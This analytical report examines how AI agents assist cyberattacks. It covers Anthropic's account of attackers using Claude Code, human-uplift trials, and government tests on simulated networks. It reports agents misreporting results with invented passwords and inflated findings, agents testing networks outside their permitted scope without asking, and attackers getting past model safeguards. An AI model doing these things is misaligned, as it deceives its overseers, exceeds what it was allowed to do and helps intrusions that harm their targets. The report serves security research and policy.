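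The two models were also well behind the best available when the study appeared in November 2026. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, used a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and found that the AI's reports could still be inaccurate or incomplete even when human testers worked alongside it. None of the three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which might make such errors much less often.

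Attackers have started to build checks into their systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose workflow re-tested whether each finding gave working access before adding it to a report. A Chinese-speaking espionage group instructed the agents it used to find software flaws to require evidence. These measures should make false completions less of a problem for attackers even if the models do not improve, at least for results that software can test.

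### The dispute over the report

Many security researchers doubted Anthropic's account when it came out. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked Ars Technica why models would give these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else had to deal with "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips" (flattery, refusals and invented answers).

The percentage measures how much of the work Claude did. Tentler assumed in his question that it measured how often Claude did what the attackers wanted, but an agent can do 90% of the work and do much of it badly. Anthropic reported that Claude produced false passwords and exaggerated its discoveries, which suggests that these attackers had some of the same frustrations as other users. Murray shared the doubts about reliability but found the basic claim unsurprising, because many of the tasks in an intrusion resemble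 the programming that Claude Code was designed for.

Another objection was that the campaign contained nothing new. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher in Britain, said that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic largely agrees. Graham told Congress that the campaign had applied existing attack techniques at scale and produced no fundamentally new ones. This objection doesn't refute the company's claim that an AI agent did most of the work.

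Ars Technica asked whether the attackers would have broken into more organisations with traditional methods and more people. Nobody can tell from this case, because there is no comparable campaign without AI, and a handful of successes among 30 targets is too few to say much about the odds. The attackers may also have been willing to accept a lower success rate because they needed far fewer people. According to PC Gamer, Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise thought AI would speed things up for a "TINY FRACTION" of attackers and probably lower their labour costs, without meaningfully changing the threat.

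The complaint about missing evidence has held up best. Published reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of the computers they used, so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Anthropic's report contained none. As Murray pointed out, defenders therefore could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Outside researchers also could not test the account.

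Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had agreements, and did not want to release them publicly. That would have helped those partners but not a chemical manufacturer without such an agreement, and everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's word. The company has since become more open, and its September 2026 report included indicators for several later operations.

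Later sources add little independent confirmation. MITRE now lists the operation in ATT&CK as the work of a "likely China nexus" group, but Anthropic's report is the only source cited for the techniques in the entry, so the entry organises the company's claims without verifying them. Graham's testimony was under oath and more detailed, but it also came from Anthropic.

Anthropic also had something to gain from the story, and Graham used it to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China. But the company disclosed that hackers had got past its safeguards, and it volunteered the false completions, which make the campaign look less impressive. There is no good reason to think Anthropic invented the case. The figures are uncertain, especially the 80 to 90%, which nobody else has been able to recalculate.

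The attribution to China is similarly hard to check. The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* noted when the report came out that Anthropic had not explained the attribution. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that China was not involved. Klein and Graham later gave some reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese groups, and its targets matched Chinese intelligence interests. The operators worked from about nine to six, took lunch breaks, and stopped for weekends and Chinese national holidays. Working hours are easy to fake, so the evidence about infrastructure matters more, but Anthropic has kept much of it private.

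Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, wondered why Chinese spies would use an American company's model when that company could watch them. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be seen, to send the US government a message. Graham said they used Claude because it was better than the models they had in China. Graham's explanation seems more likely, because the group worked hard to disguise its accounts and purpose.

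### Could less experienced groups do the same?

Anthropic concluded from the campaign that "less experienced and less resourced groups" could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind. It noted that GTG-1002 had relied mostly on free security-testing tools and had written little malicious software of its own. If an agent can use free tools, attackers should need less money and expertise.

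The campaign is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic itself described the group as well resourced. The group had built its own framework, maintained a network of disguised accounts and had operators who could judge Claude's findings. In testimony, Graham was more careful on this point than the report, saying that the attack showed AI could help "dedicated, sophisticated groups".

Still, a framework only has to be built once. Its makers can then sell it, leak it or give it away. Later users still need to check the results, but they can skip designing the system, which Klein called the hardest step. So the inference depended on frameworks of this kind reaching people who could not have built them, which had not yet happened in November 2025.

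Anthropic's later data support the idea that the framework was what mattered. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible harm. GTG-1002 scored 100. The group used 30 ATT&CK techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk users used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because it linked its techniques into a continuous attack.

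Guru and colleagues also found that a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The score measures how worrying a user's activity was, and the researchers warned that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The weak correlation therefore shows that less skilled people were asking Claude for dangerous things, but it does not show that their attacks succeeded or that skill no longer matters. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, although more low- and mid-skilled users were using it for live operations by the second half of the period.

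By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the way of working it had seen in GTG-1002 had spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to individuals, and that free attack frameworks now reproduced much of what the group had built. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how many people tried the same thing and failed.

One of them, the espionage group that told its agents to require evidence, is a fairly close parallel to GTG-1002. It had targeted roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic described a breach of an education-technology company, access to a retailer's live systems and the theft of citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Two of the operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university. They had used Claude for much of the engineering, including work on the kind of system that GTG-1002's experts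 had built largely themselves.

But the students were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The case supports Anthropic's inference for small groups with some training, but doesn't show whether people with no training could do the same. Anthropic's records are a poor way to find out, because the company can see what users ask for but mostly has to guess what they already knew.

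## Experiments with people from September 2025 to November 2026

Researchers can avoid that guesswork by running experiments with people whose skills they know. AISI commissioned RAND to run one with people less skilled than expert hackers, because there was little evidence of how much AI helped attackers at that skill level.

### RAND's trial of chatbots

Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people in a RAND experiment attempted three "attack chains", each a series of questions that led through a whole attack. The work included navigating networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds, including a few in security. RAND gave half of them leading chatbots of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

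The chatbots made little measurable difference to how many people finished. Most of the gaps between the two halves could have been due to chance, and almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. RAND calls this limited evidence that novices gain more, and the groups were small. If about half the participants were novices, RAND compared roughly 39 novices who had AI with 39 who didn't, and in groups of that size a gap of up to about 20 points can easily arise by chance.

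The results on speed are just as uncertain. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The ratios also exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish a challenge they would otherwise have given up on, they probably took longer than the other novices who finished, so the novice ratio would understate the time AI saved.

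Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift: AI gave beginners enough basic knowledge or motivation to get started and carry on, but it did not make them better at every later step. RAND advised companies to prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

Refusals also slowed participants down. The models refused at least one request from half of the people who had AI, and 40% of that half, or about one in five AI users, needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial may therefore understate how much an equally capable model without safeguards could have helped them.

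### The same challenges with an agent

A few months later, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. RAND's human participants had almost never solved the harder challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours. The researchers' instructions to the agent were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge, and their oversight was mostly dealing with programs that had hung.

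These results are compatible because AI was used differently in each experiment. In the trial, it only gave advice, which a novice could still fail to use, while in the retest the agent did nearly all of the work.

Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code now has access to offensive abilities that non-experts lacked in 2025. They thought it reasonable to assume that novices could exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

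This goes somewhat further than the experiment shows. The people giving the instructions were researchers who had already run a trial on these challenges. They knew each one had a solution and could presumably tell a hung program from a slow one. A real novice might have given up too early. Still, the instructions were so simple that it is hard to see what specialist knowledge a novice would have needed, at least for puzzles like these with nobody defending the target.

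In one case, a model found and used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. The researchers took this as a warning to companies that clean up only partly after a break-in. It also means at least one of the retest's results was probably faster and cheaper than it would have been from a fresh start.

### Better models or a different kind of tool

Between the trial and the retest, RAND changed both the models and how people used them. The retest can't show which change mattered more, but other studies suggest that both mattered.

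*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people at a 24-hour competition on a university campus. Most were undergraduates, and 22 had little or no knowledge of cybersecurity. They could ask an AI assistant for help with 17 puzzles that the organisers had written for the event. The researchers also tested four types of agent on the same puzzles, running each type with three different Claude models.

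The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32. The human participants' own prompts often held them back more than the model's reasoning did. Participants left out details the model needed, and the less skilled ones tended to repeat a request, hoping for a better answer. The agents avoided this problem because they wrote their own prompts and ran their own tools.

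But when Tang and colleagues used weaker models, the different types of agent all did similarly badly. The model seems to limit how much anyone can achieve, and a person who has to pass messages back and forth may fall well short of that limit.

A student competition in 2025 produced similar results. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared entries in which a person steered a chatbot with entries that used agents, alone or with some human steering. The entries with agents completed more of the puzzles that required repeated testing and tool use. But teams chose their own methods and could earn bonus credit for autonomous systems, so the stronger teams may have been more likely to build agents.

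picoCTF, a large annual competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs for students and other learners, gives the best idea of when things changed. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, looked at how many active newcomers solved at least one hard puzzle. In 2021, 2023 and 2024, between 20 and 26% did. In 2026, nearly half did, more than twice the share in 2025. At the top of the table, the best fifty teams all solved everything and tied, whereas a year earlier 1,500 points had separated the first from the fiftieth.

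Chatbots were already popular in 2023 and 2024, yet newcomers did about as well in those years as in 2021. Their results jumped in early 2026, around the time an agent could solve all of RAND's challenges. This fits the idea that agents changed what beginners could do and earlier chatbots mostly didn't. But Kearns and colleagues inferred AI use from how suddenly and how much the results changed, without observing who used it. The set of puzzles also varied between years.

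Some entrants in 2026 do seem to have used agents, but not very well. Their accounts submitted many wrong answers faster than a person could have typed them, and Kearns and colleagues thought several entrants had launched systems they could not fully supervise. Entrants can get away with this in a competition, but the same behaviour on a company's network would probably get an attacker caught.

### Experienced testers with an agent

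In *Beyond Automation*, Yu and colleagues tested people on a simulated company network with an internet-facing section and three internal sections behind it. This is closer to a real intrusion than a capture-the-flag challenge, where solvers know they are done when they find a hidden string. An intruder in a real network gets no such signal and has to decide which leads to follow and when to drop them.

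The researchers recruited 40 penetration testers, people who look for weaknesses in systems by breaking into them with permission, and paired them by experience. They randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours. Experts gave each confirmed weakness between 1 and 8 points, depending on its severity. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

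| | Testers without AI | Testers with AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
| Mean number of confirmed weaknesses | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached an internal system | 3 of 20 (15%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | No |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The tester with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The AI cost roughly $7.50 per participant, about 5% of what the researchers paid them.

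All 40 testers gained a foothold in the internet-facing section, so AI made no difference at that stage, but it made a large difference to whether they got any further. A 2026 agent helped these testers most clearly with moving through the network, although the NCSC had forecast in 2024 that AI would give attackers almost no help with this.

The agent working alone scored more points than the average tester with AI but never reached an internal system. Every confirmed weakness counted toward the score, wherever it was, and the agent found 22 in the outer section. It kept working on one application there without getting through. When a tester's agent stalled on the same application, the tester told it to go back to a different one, and the agent got into the internal network from there.

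This result is weaker evidence about agents than the other results are about people, because it comes from one run with one model. A second run might have gone better. A stronger model might also have changed course without help, and tests of agents on simulated networks are better evidence of how likely that is.

The median tester stepped in 44 times, or about once every eleven minutes, and nearly half of these interventions told the agent what to do next. Anthropic estimated that GTG-1002's operators made only four to six key decisions per campaign, not counting minor instructions. Testers who intervened more tended to score higher, but this doesn't show that intervening helped, since testers who get further into a network have more to decide.

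Some useful interventions took very little expertise. When one tester's agent reported that it had exhausted its options, the tester told it to keep looking, and it found another way in. A persistent beginner could have done the same. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. In other cases, experience clearly helped. One tester noticed that an attempt was taking longer than it should and asked the agent to find out why.

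A tester without AI got the highest score, 158, while the best score with AI was 135. The testers without AI also found 16 weaknesses that no AI user found, 11 of them serious. People with AI tended to attack in the same way, and 12 of the 13 who reached the internal network got in through the same application. The best hackers may therefore gain less from an agent like this one, and could even do worse if it steers them away from unusual ideas.

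All participants had practical experience, and about two-thirds had done independent testing over a sustained period or had extensive real-world experience. The study shows that agents help competent people considerably, but it can't show how a novice would have done.

### The cost of checking and control

The testers with AI submitted 411 findings, and the experts rejected 25.5% of them, or roughly 105. The testers without AI submitted 139, and judging by the published totals, the experts rejected about 19% of those, or roughly 27. The share rejected was only moderately higher with AI, but the number was about four times as large. Some of the rejected findings lacked evidence, and others repeated part of another finding. GTG-1002's operators had already lost time to false reports of success, and more than a year later, experienced people working alongside an agent still submitted some.

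The agents were also hard to keep within bounds. Yu and colleagues told participants which machines they could attack, but three-quarters of the testers with AI went beyond them, compared with a tenth of those without. Four people accounted for 87% of the out-of-scope actions in the AI group, so most testers took fairly few. In one case, an agent discovered a network outside the permitted area and tested it without asking. In another, a tester picked an option the agent had proposed, and the agent treated this as permission to continue even after identifying the target as off limits.

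Criminals have no authorised scope, but an agent that goes beyond what its operator intended can still alert defenders or break a system the operator was relying on. The finding suggests that people do not fully control an agent just by being present, because one short instruction can lead to a long series of commands.

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, of whom 159 had used language models for it in the previous year. Of those 159, 86.8% said they still had to intervene, mostly at key decision points, and 74.8% checked the output substantially before acting on it. Sixty usually gave the model a goal and let it plan the steps, and 46 of those 60 still needed to intervene.

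This is fairly good evidence that running AI unattended was not yet normal among people who do this work legally, but it is weaker evidence about criminals, who can do without some of the supervision. Of the respondents who would keep people involved even if AI could do the whole job, 65.5% gave controlling risks and safety boundaries as a reason, and 53.5% gave the need to verify results. An extortionist has less reason to worry about risks and safety boundaries, but just as much reason to verify results. Almost all respondents also appeared to be in mainland China, where the available tools may differ.

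### Competition results by level of skill

SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes results published by Hack The Box, a company that sells security training. They come from a three-day competition with 36 puzzles, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Across all teams, those with AI completed up to 1.4 times as much in the same time as those without it. Among elite teams, the figure was as high as 4.1 times. Lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it, often because their agents got stuck in loops.

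On those figures, experienced teams gained far more. However, the strongest teams gained less in the share of puzzles they solved. In Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, the solve rate of teams with AI was 3.2 times that of teams without it overall, but only 1.7 times as high among the top 5%. The company also reports that AI helped lower-ranked teams solve meaningfully more puzzles. So strong teams mainly became faster at solving puzzles they could often solve anyway, while weaker teams solved puzzles they would otherwise have missed, but wasted time along the way.

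Hack The Box also claims that people in mid-career gain most, because the AI teams' lead was largest on medium-difficulty puzzles, at 3.89 times, and fell to 2.97 times on hard ones. But these figures are grouped by puzzle difficulty, not by career stage, and people at other career stages also solve medium puzzles. The figures are compatible with the think tank CSIS's argument that mid-skilled groups benefit most, but do little to support it.

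None of this was a randomised experiment, and teams that chose to bring agents may have been keener or more skilled to begin with. Hack The Box also seems to have sorted teams by their results, so an average team with an excellent agent could have counted as elite. The company sells training, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that AI benefits well-trained people. The slowdown among weaker teams is plausible, because Tang and colleagues also saw less skilled participants waste time on repeated requests, but the exact ratios deserve little weight.

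Tang and colleagues also found that knowing how to use AI can partly substitute for knowing about security. Participants with little security knowledge but a lot of practice with AI achieved competitive scores, while some with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few puzzles. Beginners who are used to working with agents may therefore be more dangerous than their lack of security knowledge suggests. However, the study had only 41 participants, who rated their own expertise.

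### Small studies of novices

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) is a better-controlled comparison of novices and experts, but it covers only one skill, reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Attackers use it to look for flaws. The 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs in 2024 and 2025, with AI help on one that the researchers chose at random.

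The researchers scored each person's written explanation and divided the score by the time taken to get a rate of understanding. With AI, the novices' rate rose by about 98% and was no longer measurably different from the experts'. The experts' rate barely changed. The AI often recognised well-known algorithms at once, which saved novices a lot of reading, but its mistakes about security flaws misled some experts.

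These novices had about two years' experience on average. They could read the program but not run it, and they didn't have to attack anything. The AI, from the generation of GPT-4o, explained code and suggested names for its parts. Basque and colleagues showed that such help can bring a junior analyst close to an expert's level on a well-defined task. RAND's participants had newer models, but their results show that such help may matter little when a beginner has to complete a whole attack.

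*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one undergraduate through almost a year of work with an agent framework. The student had six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems but none in hacking. The framework made it easier to get started by providing an overview and some structure, and it let the student try many strategies quickly.

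The student was also one of the researchers, and the comparison group, 29 entrants in a national competition, reported their own solving times. Schachner and Wachter sensibly ran no significance tests on a single person. Their study helps explain how an agent might assist a beginner, but it can't show how much a typical beginner would gain. The student's difficulties with trust and dependence on the tool are believable.

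### Who gains most

Less experienced people probably gained most from the chatbots of 2024 and 2025, but only on limited tasks. Basque and colleagues found this for reading code, and RAND found hints of it on its easiest chain and in the first steps of the others. Experts already knew much of what a chatbot could tell them. The chatbots did not enable either group to complete difficult attacks that it could not complete without them.

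Agents changed this in 2026, at least for puzzles with a clear solution and no defenders. Novices can now gain the most ability, since an agent can take them from almost certain failure to success, while experts who could have solved the puzzle anyway mostly save time. Expert teams in the Hack The Box competition saved a lot of time, so the largest effect on the speed of attacks is likely to be among people who are already skilled.

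The best evidence that agents help a lot on an unfamiliar network comes from experienced people steering them. The testers with AI were more than four times as likely to reach an internal system, which may have required both the agent's speed and the testers' judgement about where to direct it. None of these experiments gave agents to novices on a network like that. The agent failed to get inside by itself, which suggests that a novice who only typed in a goal would often have failed too. But one tester got inside by doing little more than refusing to accept the agent's report that it had run out of options, so a persistent novice might have done much better than the agent alone.

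## Tests of agents on simulated company networks, 2025 to December 2026

Yu and colleagues ran their autonomous agent only once, with an inexpensive model. AISI has run stronger models many times on its own simulated networks, also without human guidance.

### How AISI builds and scores a range

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. Experts planted weaknesses in it that allow a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in from outside.

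AISI counts the steps an agent completes before it reaches a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. The limit is usually 100 million per run. AISI gives most models ten runs because the same model can get much further on one attempt than on another.

AISI estimated in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole chain. AISI's later posts put this at about 20 hours. The steps vary a lot in difficulty. The best run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take the expert only about 6 of the 14 hours.

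### Progress on The Last Ones

| Model | Token limit | Average steps (of 32) | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
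| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |

Some of this progress came from better models and some from letting them work for longer. AISI found that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of levelling off. For Opus 4.6, it added about six steps. If that continued, another tenfold increase would take Opus 4.6 to about 22 steps, which Mythos Preview averaged with a tenth of the tokens Opus 4.6 would need.

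A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so a run ten times as long would cost around $850. That is less than most companies would pay an expert for 20 hours of work. AISI pointed out that an operator needs no particular technical skill to use more tokens, so a beginner with some money can buy part of the improvement.

Mythos Preview's ten attempts were more uneven than its average suggests. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it finished, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the outcomes probably depended on a few hard steps in the middle, and the model could often finish once it was past them.

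AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer that runs machinery in a factory or power plant. The best models of February 2026 completed fewer than two steps on average. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed, but AISI noted that it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The company had not released a new model in between, so a test result can go out of date even while the model's name stays the same.

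By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones, according to the news site The Decoder.

### How fast the length of feasible tasks doubles

Two ranges are too few to measure a trend, so AISI uses a larger set of self-contained puzzles. It estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per puzzle, that length was 16 minutes.

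In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' figure was doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months, but Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's puzzles of eight hours or more roughly seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model for hacking at its release.

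AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the exact doubling time is uncertain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the puzzles and relied on estimates for the rest. Progress was still clearly fast, since leaving out any one of the earlier models keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on general programming tasks give a similar 4.2 months. But only six puzzles were long enough to test the newest models, which solved nearly all of them, so the set can't show where those models would start to fail or how fast progress was by then.

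### How far behind the freely downloadable models are

Developers cannot watch for misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run in private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones.

The stronger of the two, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on the puzzles as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

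The wider gap on the range suggests that open models were weaker at long operations than at single tasks, although AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, but a run of 100 million tokens cost only $1.19, compared with about $46 for GLM-5.2. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts help only if some succeed, and they increase the risk of detection on a network where failures trigger alerts.

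The lag is a rough guide to how long defenders have before criminals can get the same abilities without safeguards. AISI warned that the lag might not hold for the larger jumps that began with Mythos Preview. If it did hold for the models AISI tested next, open-weight models would match them in the first half of 2027.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the American security company SpecterOps helped to build the range and that the NCSC helped to review its security design. The office, network management and research systems are kept separate. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and automated security software runs on the machines.

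The Last Ones had a known solution because its builders had planted every weakness the agent needed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no intentionally planted route, so an agent had to find an unintended one.

GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every run it completed (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). According to Zorz, its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly finished The Last Ones, failed every time.

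The agents received only an objective. According to AISI, they formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. Agents had not behaved this way on any of the institute's earlier ranges. This also differs from the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025, in which Claude mostly applied known techniques with existing tools.

AISI listed many limits on the result:

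- It had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions might have refused some of the work.
- The security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to an intrusion.
- One of Windows' stronger built-in protections was off, because it did not work well on the simulated machines.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A configuration mistake let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, as the designers had intended them to.
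- The goal was narrow, and the network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment.

The first five made the agents' job easier. The mistake matters most for the claim that the agents broke through a hardened network, because it let them skip part of the route. Real administrators also make configuration mistakes, so finding and using one is a realistic skill. But the runs are poor evidence of how the agents would have fared against the outer defences.

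It is less clear whether the last limit made the simulated network easier or harder to attack than a real one. Cloud services often come with better monitoring, which would have made an attack harder. But old equipment and careless users usually help an intruder, and few small companies have had a government agency review their network. An ordinary company may well be easier to break into than Zero Energy, at least until somebody notices the intruder.

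In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, but Zero Energy probably was not fully hardened, because a protection was switched off and updates were missing.

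### What the ranges show about speed and skill

The tests are limited evidence of how agents compare with people on speed. For The Last Ones, AISI published an estimate of how long an expert would take but measured the agents' work mainly in tokens. For Zero Energy, it published the agents' times but no human time to compare them with. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, which shows how quickly agents are improving.

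Fifteen hours is also a long time for an intruder to remain unnoticed, and a company with staff watching its network overnight would have had many chances to interrupt a typical Zero Energy run. CrowdStrike's average breakout time for criminals in 2025 was 29 minutes, but that figure covers only the start of an intrusion, so the two are not directly comparable. The agent more clearly saves labour, because it worked through those hours without a person and an attacker could run several agents at once on different targets.

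The evidence on skill is stronger. On Zero Energy, a person gave the agents only an objective, and they chose their own approach throughout. This goes well beyond RAND's retest, in which an agent solved shorter challenges in under an hour each. However, software could check whether the agents had met the objective, unlike an instruction to find anything valuable in a stranger's network.

AISI's staff supplied the network access, set up the agent and turned off the safeguards. A beginner would also have to reach that starting point. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but it thought a person steering the agent could improve the results.

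*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that expertise still helped when using the models of mid-2026. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, built eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, and a separate set of 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The best of the six systems tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 31.7% of the network tasks and 16.1% of the web tasks.

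Liu and colleagues then gave the agents some information that an experienced person might have worked out, such as the layout of the network and its flaws. The success rates rose to 46.3% and 33.0%. The information doubled the success rate on the web tasks but helped less inside the networks, where the best system still failed more than half the tasks after being told which flaws to use. Lack of knowledge was evidently not its only problem, and agents often failed to link several steps together.

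GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so its low scores here show why one range isn't enough to judge a model. Liu and colleagues used different budgets, and their networks contained many services with no exploitable flaw, which an agent could waste time on. The Astra models would probably score much higher on these networks, but nobody has published results for them.

### Tests in which somebody fights back

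On a network with no active defenders, an intruder can keep trying until something works. If defenders are watching, each attempt risks ending the attack. Suppose they have a 2% chance of detecting the agent at each of 32 steps, and detection ends the attack. An agent that makes no technical mistakes would then finish only about 52% of its runs. At 5% per step, it would finish about 19%, and at 10%, about 3%. In practice, the chance of detection varies from step to step and one alarm doesn't always stop an intruder, but a small risk at each step still adds up over a long attack.

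Scores on a passive network don't measure the risk of detection. They could overstate or understate how well an agent would perform on a defended network, because an agent that isn't penalized for noise has no reason to be quiet. It might act more carefully if its instructions said that an alarm would end the run, but this would probably slow it down.

Some networks in *AgentCyberRange* had security software, and some had honeypots, which are decoy machines that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. The agents sometimes got past the security software by altering their malicious code, but they also touched the decoys and left other warning signs. Irregular's results also suggest that agents are weaker at evasion than at attack. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of its individual network attack tests, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to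 100%. On evasion, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Better evasion apparently does not explain why GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy when GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

*ZERO-APT* (2026) describes a stricter way of scoring. In one scenario, an agent has to steal data in four stages against an AI defender, and a single detection counts as failure. This rule suits espionage better than extortion, since extortionists announce themselves anyway once they have the data.

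In a September 2026 test, the consultancy Booz Allen had nine American and nine Chinese models attempt a full intrusion, without help, into a network that was defended in some way. Only Claude Mythos reached the end, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The models had none of the supporting software that real attackers would use, and the headline indicates that adding a cheap program was enough to erase the ranking. The failures of the other 17 models therefore don't show that they would fail in a real attack.

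*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, testing an attacking agent on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders could repair weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond during the attack.

| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small test network (6 machines) | Captured every target | Captured none, against the best defence |
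| Larger test network (30 machines) | Captured every target | Captured none, against the best defence |
| Military intelligence exercise | Controlled all 16 machines | Controlled none |
| Company exercise | Controlled most or all machines | Controlled 45% fewer, and advanced a third as fast |

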